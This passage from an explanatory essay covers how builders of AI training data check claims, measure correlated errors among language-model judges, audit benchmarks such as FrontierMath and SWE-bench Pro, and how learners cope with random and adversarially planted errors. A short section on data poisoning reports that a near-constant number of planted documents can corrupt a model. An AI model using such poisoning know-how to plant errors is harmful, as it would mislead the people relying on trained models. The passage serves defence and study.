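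False statements can also pass a test by chance. Suppose researchers test 1,000 proposed treatments, of which 100 work. Their trials detect 80 percent of the treatments that work, but 5 percent of the useless ones also appear to work by chance.

```
working treatments that pass     100 × 80% =  80
useless treatments that pass     900 ×  5% =  45
useless among those that pass    45 / 125  =  36%
```

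A test that lets through only 5 percent of useless candidates can still leave an error rate of 36 percent among those it accepts, if most of the candidates tested are useless.

Experiments are also slow. As Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but testing whether it is good for people in general would take years.

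### A model that checks its own claims

Experiments are slow and experts are expensive, so one alternative is to have a language model check claims against what it already knows. Choi (2026), in *Autolearn*, built a three-stage system that checks new documents this way and then trains the model on the results.

1. The system measures the model's average prediction loss on each passage. A high loss means that the model did not expect this text, so the content is probably new to it.
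2. The model writes questions and answers about each surprising passage. Some cover background facts, others ask whether a particular cause could have the effect that the passage claims, and the rest ask whether the consequences conflict with anything known. The model then judges each answer without seeing the passage. If it rejects an answer about a cause or a consequence, the questioning stops there.
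3. The system trains the model on the passage, the approved answers and a note about any doubt that stopped the questioning. It also adjusts a setting of the training procedure, with the aim of making the model learn more strongly from passages that passed more questions.

Choi tested the system mainly on Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, using 60 short science passages. Twenty contained facts that the model already knew, 20 described real discoveries made after its training, and 20 contained plausible falsehoods. The known passages had a loss of 1.25, while both the discoveries and the falsehoods averaged about 2.2. Surprise therefore showed what was new to the model, but not what was true. The questions had to do that, and they mostly failed. (Choi left one falsehood out of this comparison because it overlapped with a known passage.)

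| Passages | Passed every question | Average share of questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 discoveries | 14 (70%) | 82% |
| 19 falsehoods | 13 (68%) | 79% |

If a builder accepted only the passages that passed every question, the miss rate would be 68 percent. In an even mix of discoveries and falsehoods, this check would raise the share of true passages from 50 percent to about 50.6 percent. Autolearn keeps all of these passages and uses the adjusted setting to make the model learn less from the doubtful ones. But in Choi's test, the model answered 31.1 percent of the questions about the discoveries correctly with or without the adjustment. Choi expects the adjustment to matter in larger experiments.

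Autolearn taught the model some facts. The model named the right base material for a new graphene semiconductor in 6 percent of 50 attempts before training and in up to 54 percent afterwards. Its average over all 21 questions about the discoveries rose from 26.9 to 31.1 percent, compared with 29.3 percent after ordinary training on the passages. Choi attributes the gain to the question-and-answer format, which also reduced memorization of exact wording. Before training, paraphrases of the passages were 2.20 times as unexpected to the model as the originals. Autolearn lowered this ratio to 2.10, while ordinary training at best barely changed it.

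The falsehoods did not visibly mislead the model. Its accuracy on direct questions about them was 42.1 percent before training. At one of the faster learning rates, it rose to 50.5 percent with Autolearn and 47.4 percent with ordinary training. These percentages are consistent with a test of 19 questions, in which case the two methods differ by less than one question.

Choi points out that a passage can be right at every step and still reach a false conclusion, a weakness that better questions might not fix. For example, a passage might say that aspirin makes blood less likely to clot, that clots cause heart attacks, and that healthy old people will therefore live longer if they take aspirin every day. A model that checks each mechanism will find nothing wrong, because the mechanisms are real but don't show how the benefits compare with the harms. When researchers gave about 19,000 healthy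 older people daily aspirin or a placebo, in a trial published in 2018, the aspirin did not lengthen their lives and made serious bleeding more common.

Another problem is that a model with a consistently wrong belief will approve new errors that match it. The results also varied between runs. For example, a passage that passed one of two questions in one run passed all 18 in another. Choi suggests adding other models as checkers, which helps to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes.

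Self-checking works better when the model can use tools that don't depend on its beliefs. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) had models split a solution into claims, check them in order with algebra software and other tools, and start again from the first mistake. In one example, a solver asked for all the roots of an equation answers 2 and −1. Both numbers satisfy the equation, so checking them doesn't reveal that a root is missing. The solver had reached x² = 4 along the way and overlooked −2. The method catches this by checking whether the solver found every solution of x² = 4.

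This raised average accuracy to 63.8 percent across five sets of mathematics problems and four models, compared with 50.3 percent for the best competing method. Zou and colleagues also prove that a solution that passes is correct and complete, provided the list of claims covers everything that matters and each check is reliable. The aspirin argument would fail the first condition because its list omits the bleeding.

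### Sutton's argument for self-verification

In 2001 Sutton argued that an AI system has to verify its own knowledge. He wanted it to do this by acting in the world, which Autolearn doesn't do.

*Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) starts from the observation that any large body of knowledge will contain errors. If people have to find and correct them, the system can never grow beyond what people can monitor and understand. The paper concludes that a system can build up and keep only as much knowledge as it can verify itself, and calls this the Verification Principle.

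His main evidence comes from games. Many early chess programs followed hand-written rules about which moves to make in which kinds of position. The more rules programmers added, the more the rules interfered with one another, and the programs needed constant repair. Programs that searched through possible moves replaced these rule-based programs, because a search shows where a move leads without a rule about it. Even Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, depended on people to tune its formula for scoring positions, while TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, improved its own.

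Sutton also explains why so few systems verify what they know. A planning program can use the statement "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor" as it stands. To verify it, a robot has to find the stairs, open doors, get past people and recognize the lunchroom, and it needs a separate test of whether it has arrived. Sutton found that robots of the time typically had the routines for moving around but not the test of success. If such a robot mistook something for a doorway and couldn't get through, it would not learn from the mistake how to recognize doorways better.

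The principle hasn't held up as a claim about how large a body of knowledge can become. Language models now contain far more information than any group of people could monitor, and they can verify little of it by acting. The principle is more accurate as a claim about reliability. Zou's models could test their claims with algebra software. Choi's model, which had only its memory to check against, could hardly tell discoveries from falsehoods.

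Much important knowledge, such as the history of ancient Assyria, can't be tried out at all. Historians can still test some claims by predicting what traces the past should have left. An Assyrian list of officials mentions an eclipse of the Sun in one official's year. Astronomers can calculate when past eclipses happened, and historians generally match this one to 15 June 763 BC, which dates much of the rest of the list. Many other events left no such trace. For example, the evidence that Caesar said "The die is cast" at the Rubicon comes from surviving accounts written more than a century later.

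Rare events are hard to test for a different reason. Suppose an engineer claims that a dam will fail no more than once in 10,000 years on average. To support this at the usual 95 percent level of confidence by observation alone, someone would have to watch the dam for about 30,000 years without a failure, since

```
(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 5%
```

Watching 1,000 dams for 30 years gives as much experience as watching one dam for 30,000 years, but only if the dams are similar enough to count as one group, which also has to be checked.

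*Explaining Richard Sutton's AI Research Slogans* includes Sutton's later advice not to ask a system to know what it can't verify. Taken strictly, this advice would exclude most of history and most of what engineers say about disasters. A builder who needs such knowledge has to accept it on weaker evidence and record what that evidence is.

### Why no check is enough by itself

Better versions of all six methods will appear, but three old arguments from philosophy apply to those as well.

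To find out whether a check is reliable, we have to test it on statements we already know to be true or false. But we need a reliable check to know which statements are true or false. Philosophers call this circle the *problem of the criterion* and have discussed it since antiquity. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described two ways to deal with it. We can start from particular truths and judge methods by them, or start from a method and judge particular claims by it. In both cases, the starting point remains unchecked.

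Formal proof, for instance, depends on the code of the kernel that checks it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, an expert on formal verification, published a Lean proof, made with the help of AI, that seemed to refute the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers open since 1937. While looking into objections, he found that the same technique made Lean accept "False", a statement from which anything follows. The kernel lacked a necessary test, as IT之家 reported in *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026). The developers released a fix the day they received the report. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which let a few lines pass as a proof of the theorem, though Anthropic had needed 13 million lines to formalize it.

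In these cases people started from particular truths. They were surer that "False" has no proof than that the kernel was sound, so they blamed the kernel. The problem of the criterion shows that no set of checks can establish its own reliability without assuming something, but checks can still be reliable, and we can still improve them. For example, programmers have written versions of the Lean kernel in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

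The second argument comes from the physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out in 1906 that a scientist never tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, at least one of these premises is false, but we can't tell from the failure which one. With four premises there are 16 combinations of true and false, and a failed prediction excludes only the one in which all four are true. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point in 1951 from physics to all our beliefs, including logic and mathematics, and it is now known as the *Duhem–Quine thesis*.

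Astronomers met the problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus did not move as Newton's law of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and rejected the assumption that there were no more planets. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. Mercury did not move as predicted either, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody confirmed its existence, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. The same kind of failed prediction was caused by a missing planet in one case and a faulty law in the other.

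The thesis proves that logic alone can't identify the false premise from one failed prediction, but it may still be possible to find that premise with more tests. If a robot can't get through a doorway, the doorway detector may be wrong, the door may be locked, or a wheel may be stuck. Driving the robot across an open floor tests the wheel without involving the door. Each further test also relies on assumptions, but these can differ from those of earlier tests, so with enough such tests a builder can often narrow the fault down to one premise.

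The third argument concerns general statements, which cover more cases than anyone can test and can fail even after many successful tests. For example, n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. In mathematics, a proof can sometimes cover all the cases at once. For statements about the world, a proof has to start from general premises, such as laws of nature, and those rest on a finite number of observations.

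So we cannot be certain that a rule has no exceptions, but tests can show that exceptions are rare. If a rule holds in 300 cases drawn at random, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails in less than about 1 percent of the cases in the group we drew from. The first 40 numbers were not a random sample, and a number picked at random below a million would probably have exposed the faulty rule at once. The result applies only to the group we sampled, so we would learn nothing about London from 300 random Januaries in Sydney.

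## Combining checks and measuring how many errors remain

Every check lets some false statements through, so a builder will often run a second check on whatever the first one accepts. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same statements.

Suppose each of two checks misses 10 percent of false statements. If they fail independently, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%. Of the 50,000 false statements in the example of a million statements, 500 get through both checks, compared with 5,000 through a single check.

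Now suppose that 5 percent of the false statements are invisible to both checks, because both rely on the same mistaken textbook. This is a *shared blind spot*. Each check still misses 10 percent overall, so besides the blind spot it misses another 5 of every 100 false statements. If the checks are independent outside the blind spot, then k of them together miss a share of

```
b + (1 − b) × ((m − b) / (1 − b))^k
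```

where m is the miss rate of each check and b is the size of the blind spot. With m = 10%, b = 5% and k = 2, this gives about 5.3 percent.

| Number of checks | False statements left, independent checks | False statements left, 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 2,632 |
| 3 | 50 | 2,507 |
| 4 | 5 | 2,500 |

With the blind spot, the second check removes less than half of the remaining errors and the third removes hardly any. No matter how many checks of this kind the builder adds, 2,500 false statements remain.

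### Different language models make the same mistakes

The cheapest way to get a second check is to ask another language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,032. When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

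Models more often gave the same wrong answer when they came from the same company. They also did so when they were more accurate, even after the researchers controlled for company, size and design. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed.

Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error, and this will happen more often with accurate models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it compared answered incorrectly, and mistakes in the key may explain some of these too.

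In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. This study had a more reliable answer key, based on the majority answer of 100 people for each pair. The models were wrong 28 to 36 percent of the time, partly because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. If the models' errors had been independent given the difficulty of each pair, a majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

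All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than one question. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent models of this accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent of such questions.

Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of independent votes:

```
k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18
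```

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. r is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when all models fail on exactly the same questions. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only about 2.6 votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators on these questions was 5.8.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave 400 pairs of responses to three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and asked which response in each pair was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. So when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 percent of the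 time. For comparison, in the example with the 5 percent blind spot, the second check misses 53 percent of what the first one missed.

Both experiments concern judgements about language and quality, but a test on law suggests that models' errors overlap nearly as much on plain facts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the votes don't show which model to believe. With 15 models, some of those right answers were also probably lucky guesses.

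### Choosing checks that fail for different reasons

A builder who already has one check should judge a second by how many of the first check's misses it catches, since its overall miss rate can be misleading. Suppose the first check misses 10 percent of false statements and the builder can add either of two others. One also misses 10 percent but shares the first check's 5 percent blind spot, so the two together leave 2,632 of the 50,000 false statements. The other misses 30 percent, but independently of the first, so those two leave 10% × 30% = 3%, or 1,500, which makes it the better addition despite its higher miss rate.

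Hossain and colleagues found something similar among models. They also tested five small models with public weights, which were right only 66 percent of the time. The errors of small and leading models had an average correlation of 0.07, compared with about 0.4 between two leading models. These averages imply that a small model would catch at least as many of a leading model's errors as another leading model would. But it would also reject about a third of the leading model's correct decisions, so someone would have to resolve many disagreements. Adding the five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.88 to 3.83. This mixed panel also had the most accurate majority vote on one dataset, but on the other it scored 91.5 percent, while the three strongest models alone scored 93.3 percent.

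Small variations on the same model don't help much. Hossain and colleagues asked the same models in two styles and found that errors were just as correlated across styles as within one. Two copies of a model that differed only in the random numbers used during training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven models judge each of 250 items repeatedly and found that verdicts on the same item were strongly correlated in every setting it examined. Asking again therefore adds little independent evidence.

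Changing the kind of evidence usually helps more. If news sites have copied an invented first name from one another, another news site is a poor check, and so is a model trained on them. A birth register can also contain mistakes, but an anonymous edit to an encyclopedia would not have caused them. In mathematics, a reviewer who reads the original solution first can easily make the same mistake. Scale AI's *Math* describes a simple way to avoid this. A second group solved each school-level problem without seeing the first group's answer, and the company discarded every problem on which the answers differed.

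To measure the overlap, a builder can run both checks on statements already known to be false. If each check misses 100 out of 1,000 and the checks are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same statements. If both miss 53 of the same statements, they tend to miss the same kinds of errors. This test covers only errors that somebody has already found. A builder can add invented errors, but these may be easier to spot than the ones people believe.

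### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how reliable several checkers are from their verdicts alone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out for language models. In outline:

1. Take the majority verdict on each statement as a first guess at the truth.
2. Using that guess, estimate how often each checker accepts false statements and rejects true ones.
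3. Use these error rates to work out a new probability that each statement is true, giving more weight to the checkers that look reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This may look circular, but agreement rates do contain information about accuracy. Suppose checkers A, B and C are each equally likely to be wrong about true and false statements, and better than guessing. A and B agree on 74 percent of statements, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. For each pair, subtract the share of disagreements from the share of agreements, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If errors are independent, each of these numbers equals the product of (2 × accuracy − 1) for the two checkers. So for A,

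```
(2 × accuracy − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64
```

which makes A's accuracy 90 percent. The same calculation gives 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C, and no one had to look up a single answer.

The calculation can be badly wrong if the checkers are not independent. Suppose A is still right 90 percent of the time, but B and C run on the same model, always return the same verdict, and are right 70 percent of the time. A then agrees with each of them on 66 percent of statements. The formula puts the accuracy of B and C at 100 percent and that of A at 66 percent. It ranks the best checker last because it counts the identical verdicts of B and C as independent confirmation.

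Knowing each checker's true error rates doesn't fully solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three annotators, two of which share mistakes. Combining the correct error rates as if the annotators were independent produces the wrong label. In Kohli's experiments, the Dawid–Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with the answer key. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) proposes counting all the agents that run on one model as about one vote. This would fix the example with B and C, but not cases where models from different companies share a misconception.

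*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that if checkers' errors can depend on each other in any way, their verdicts can at best give a range for the error rates. To narrow that range, someone has to find out whether some of the statements are true. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, applied the Dawid–Skene method to two language models but started it from 400 items that people had labelled. Some outside information was necessary anyway, because two checkers give only one agreement rate from which to estimate at least two unknown accuracies.

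### Auditing a random sample

An *audit* measures the remaining errors directly. The builder draws statements at random from those that passed every check, and specialists examine each one much more carefully than the checks did. Because the sample is random, its error rate estimates that of the whole store.

Suppose auditors find 6 errors in a sample of 600 statements. The best estimate of the error rate is 1 percent, but the sample could easily have contained a few more or fewer errors by chance, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.2 percent. In a store of 860,000 statements, that is about 3,000 to 19,000 errors. To halve the width of the interval, the builder needs to have about four times as many statements checked. If auditors found 24 errors in 2,400 statements, the interval would run from 0.6 to 1.5 percent.

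A knowledge store with no errors in 300 randomly sampled statements could still have an error rate of up to about 1 percent. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, the auditors would have to check about 3,000 statements and find no errors.

The sample size is the number of statements rather than the number of verdicts, because several verdicts on the same statement provide overlapping information. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs of responses, had ten models judge each pair, and tested whether the models significantly preferred the response that the dataset marks as better. On questions that tested whether a response keeps to the point, treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations gave a significant result in 79 percent of the samples, compared with 52 percent when each pair was counted once.

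Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose the auditor misses 20 percent of errors and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of true statements. If e is the real error rate, the auditor will flag a share of 0.8 × e + 0.005 × (1 − e). Setting this equal to the observed 1 percent gives

```
e = (0.01 − 0.005) / (0.8 − 0.005) = 0.63%
```

About three of the six statements flagged in the sample of 600 would be true. The same correction changes the interval from 0.4–2.2 percent to roughly 0–2.1 percent, so this audit couldn't show that there were any errors. Reducing false alarms takes little work, because another specialist has to examine only the six flagged statements. Misses are harder to measure, because they are among the 594 statements that the auditor accepted.

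A plain random sample also spends very little effort on the statements that matter most. In the earlier example of 20 premises with 50 conclusions each, a random sample of 60 out of the 1,020 pieces would contain only about one premise. The builder could instead examine all 20 premises and draw 40 of the 1,000 conclusions at random. Suppose 2 premises are wrong, and 1 of the 40 conclusions is wrong because of a slip of its own. To estimate the overall error rate, the builder has to undo the uneven sampling:

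```
wrong premises       2 of 20              2
wrong conclusions    1/40 × 1,000   =    25
overall              27 / 1,020     =   2.6%
```

The raw figure of 3 errors in 60, or 5 percent, would have been too high. Correcting the 2 wrong premises is more urgent than correcting the 25 wrong conclusions, because 100 other pieces depend on those premises.

### What audits of careful work have found

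FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and other experts reviewed every one. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, also had a random subsample reviewed a second time, and about 1 in 20 of those problems needed correction. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the institute estimated an error rate of 7 percent at the original release and used 10 percent as a conservative figure in October 2025.

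Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* notes that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then went through them, and the new version, published on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems, which leaves 338.

The early estimate came from a random sample, so sampling was probably not the main problem. If both reviews counted the same kinds of error, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight, while the auditor in the example catches 80 percent. Solving one of these problems can take a specialist hours or days, so the reviewers may have followed the author's solution instead of finding their own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical and reports that all the models scored higher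 on the new version. At least some models had presumably lost points for correct answers.

OpenAI found a similar share of faults in SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes a hidden set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified, which had too many problems of its own. In July, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. For example, some tests checked for details that the task never mentioned, while others let incomplete solutions pass.

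The audit began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Together they found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automatic analysis. They found 249, or 34.1 percent. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks and the agents in 4.1 percent.

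Both routes covered only the flagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any broken ones among the other 445. If the filter caught 90 percent of the tasks that the engineers would call broken, the real number would be about 277, or 38 percent. Engineers could test this by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that a separate audit of the whole set found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because a task whose tests check too little is broken but still solvable.

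Neither figure applies to ordinary knowledge, because a FrontierMath problem is wrong if any part of a long solution is wrong, and most statements in a foundation are much simpler. But a builder shouldn't assume that material has an error rate of only one or two percent just because experts selected it carefully.

### When to stop checking

Further checking is no longer worth paying for when removing one more false statement costs more than the damage that statement would do. Suppose each check costs 2 cents per statement, wrongly rejects 10 percent of the true statements it tests, and shares the 5 percent blind spot. The builder starts with the million statements and runs each check only on those the previous checks accepted.

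| Check | False statements removed | Cost of checking per false statement removed | True statements lost per false statement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45,000 | $0.44 | 2 |
| Second | 2,368 | $7.26 | 36 |
| Third | 125 | $124 | 617 |

If losing a true statement costs 10 cents, the full cost of removing a false one is about $0.65 with the first check, $11 with the second and $186 with the third. When a false statement does $5 of damage and nothing depends on it, the builder should stop after the first check. A false premise with 50 statements that depend on it could do up to 51 times as much damage, or $255, so even the third check would be worth its cost for such a premise.

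But a different kind of check may be better value. Suppose an expert charges 20 cents per statement, ten times as much, misses 10 percent of false statements independently of the first two checks, and rejects 10 percent of true ones. As the third check, the expert would remove 2,368 false statements at about $68 each, including the cost of the lost true ones. That is still too much for a statement that nothing else depends on, but it is the cheapest next step for premises.

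All these costs depend on the error rate, which the builder can only estimate from an audit. If the real rate is half the estimate, removing each error costs about twice as much as expected. The builder can calculate the costs at both ends of the audit's interval for the error rate, and needs a larger audit only if the two ends lead to different decisions.

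## What a learning system does with the errors that remain

The system will learn from some false statements no matter how long its builder spends checking. How much harm they do depends heavily on whether the errors are random or coherent. Theorists have worked out the limits for two extreme cases, purely random errors and errors that an adversary plants to mislead the learner. Most errors in real training text fall between the two.

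### Random errors make learning slower

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) describes a customs official who has to learn to recognize smugglers by their appearance. During training the official searches every traveller, so each traveller becomes an example labelled "smuggler" or "not a smuggler". Afterwards the official picks one rule from a fixed list of candidates.

If all the labels are correct, the official can pick any rule that agrees with every example. With 1,000 candidate rules, about 54 examples are enough to be 98 percent sure that this rule is wrong about no more than 20 percent of travellers, because a worse rule would almost never agree with all 54.

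Now suppose that the official sometimes overlooks a hidden package, or blames a traveller for somebody else's. Perhaps no rule agrees with every example any more, so the official has to choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. If a share n of the labels is wrong at random, the correct rule disagrees with a share n of the examples. A rule that is wrong about 20 percent of travellers disagrees with

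```
0.2 × (1 − n) + 0.8 × n  =  n + 0.2 × (1 − 2n)
```

The first term covers cases where the rule is wrong and the label is right, and the second covers cases where the rule is right and the label is wrong. The gap between the good rule and the bad one is therefore 0.2 × (1 − 2n), which shrinks as n grows.

| Wrong labels | Correct rule disagrees with | Bad rule disagrees with | Gap | Examples needed (no errors = 1) |
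|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 20 points | 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 12 points | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40% | 44% | 4 points | 25 |
| 45% | 45% | 47% | 2 points | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none | no number is enough |

As in an audit, twice the precision takes four times as many examples, so the number of examples grows as 1/(1 − 2n)². At an error rate n of 50 percent, the labels contain no information. At any lower rate, random errors increase the amount of data needed but don't limit the accuracy the official can eventually reach. The official doesn't need to know n beforehand, because the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules is an estimate of it.

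Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take too much computation to be practical. Angluin and Laird prove that this problem is NP-complete even for some very simple kinds of rules, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. For some families of rules, they found a faster method that doesn't need to find the best-fitting rule.

The result also assumes that every example is equally likely to have a wrong label. Angluin and Laird give an example where this assumption fails, using a class that contains two kinds of item, a and b. Kind a makes up 10 percent of the examples, and 60 percent of its labels are wrong. Kind b makes up the other 90 percent, and 48 percent of its labels are wrong. On average 49.2 percent of the labels are wrong, which is still less than half. The correct rule disagrees with that same share of the examples, but a rule that leaves out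 a disagrees with only 47.2 percent. The learner therefore chooses the wrong rule, and more data makes this more certain. Similarly, a low average error rate in a foundation doesn't help with a subject on which most of the statements are wrong.

### Planted errors limit the accuracy a learner can reach

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume instead that an adversary chooses the errors. The adversary knows the correct rule and how the learner works, and can plant any example with any label. Kearns and Li prove that if the learner is to be wrong in less than a share e of cases, the share of planted examples has to be below

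```
e / (1 + e)
```

A learner can keep its error to at most 10 percent only if less than 9.1 percent of its examples are planted. The proof constructs two situations that produce exactly the same data. Suppose a learner has to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and receives these pictures.

| Mushroom | Pictures labelled "edible" | Pictures labelled "poisonous" |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 900 | 0 |
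| Green | 0 | 900 |
| Red | 100 | 100 |
| White | 100 | 100 |

Red mushrooms may be edible and white ones poisonous, in which case the adversary planted 100 white pictures labelled "edible" and 100 red ones labelled "poisonous". Or the colours may be reversed. Either way, the adversary planted 200 of the 2,200 pictures, or 9.1 percent, and the data doesn't show which case is real. If the learner guesses wrongly, it will misjudge a tenth of the edible mushrooms and a tenth of the poisonous ones. Collecting more pictures doesn't help as long as the adversary plants the same proportion of them.

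Random errors at the same rate would have done almost no damage, because they would have been spread over all four kinds of mushroom. About 91 percent of the red mushrooms would have had the right label, so counting the labels would have given the right answer. The adversary puts all the errors in the two rare kinds, where only 100 false pictures are needed to match 100 true ones.

For a rare subject, the share of errors in the whole collection matters much less than the number of errors on that subject. If ten accurate documents describe an obscure medicine, ten false ones are enough to put the facts in doubt, even if the collection also contains billions of documents about other things. Language models seem to have a similar weakness. Krestnikov cites a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of planted documents needed to corrupt a model stays nearly constant as models grow.

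Kearns and Li also show that a learner can tolerate a low rate of planted errors. If the planted share is below a quarter of e, a learner with enough examples can get its own error rate below e by choosing a rule that disagrees with close to the fewest examples. With 2 percent planted errors, however cleverly placed, the learner could therefore keep its error rate to little more than 8 percent.

The limits are much stricter when the learner sees only examples of one label. For instance, suppose a learner sees only members of a class and must find which combination of ten yes-or-no features defines it. It can keep its error below 10 percent only if less than about 1.1 percent of the examples are planted. With one label, even purely random labelling errors are subject to the limit of e/(1 + e) for most kinds of rules, because no examples from outside the class contradict a false member. This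 is a reason to keep documents that list common misconceptions and explain why they are wrong. A filter that looks for false statements could easily discard them.

A learner can also reduce the damage by answering with probabilities. In the mushroom example, a learner that calls red and white mushrooms edible half the time is wrong about 5 percent of mushrooms in either situation, instead of risking an error on 10 percent. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that this works in general. If the planted share is n, the lowest error that a learner with fixed answers can guarantee is n/(1 − n), and random answers cut it in half. Theorists had known since 1999 that no learner could do better than half, but with a reasonable number of examples they had only managed to reduce the error to six sevenths of the fixed-answer figure. A builder can apply this result by storing a disputed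 statement with a probability instead of marking it true or false.

### Many possible answers make random errors less harmful

The 50 percent limit applies to labels with two possible values. With more possible answers, the right one can still be the most common when most answers are wrong, as it was for the ten pupils who made unrelated slips. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, calculate that labels with k possible values contain some information until the error rate reaches (k − 1)/k, which is 75 percent for four values. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its limit is above 99.99 percent.

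Peng and Jin tested this on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a model design that OpenAI published in 2019. They trained it on about 9 billion tokens of web text. In the noisiest run, half of the tokens the model had to predict were random, but the researchers doubled the total amount of training so that it still saw as many correct tokens as before. Its prediction loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which means the typical probability of the right token fell from about 1 in 18 to 1 in 36.

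Peng and Jin call this increase modest, and there is reason to think that little of it reflects a poorer grasp of the language. Suppose a model learned the language as well as before and also learned that half the tokens are random. It would give each real continuation about half its former probability, which would add ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. That would bring the loss to 3.56 and account for nearly the whole increase. The order of the likely words would stay the same, so the model's first choice would rarely change.

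They explain this resistance by the way training combines examples. Each example produces a small adjustment to the weights, and the training software adds up the adjustments from a batch of examples before applying them. At the start of training, adjustments from correct examples pointed in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.52 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For corrupted examples the average was 0.001, so their adjustments largely cancelled out. With half of the examples corrupted, the combined adjustment from the correct ones was 3.0 times as large as that from the corrupted ones in batches of four, and 3.8 times as large in batches of eight. At high error rates, training failed to converge with the normal batch size, and the run with 50 percent errors needed batches twelve times as large.

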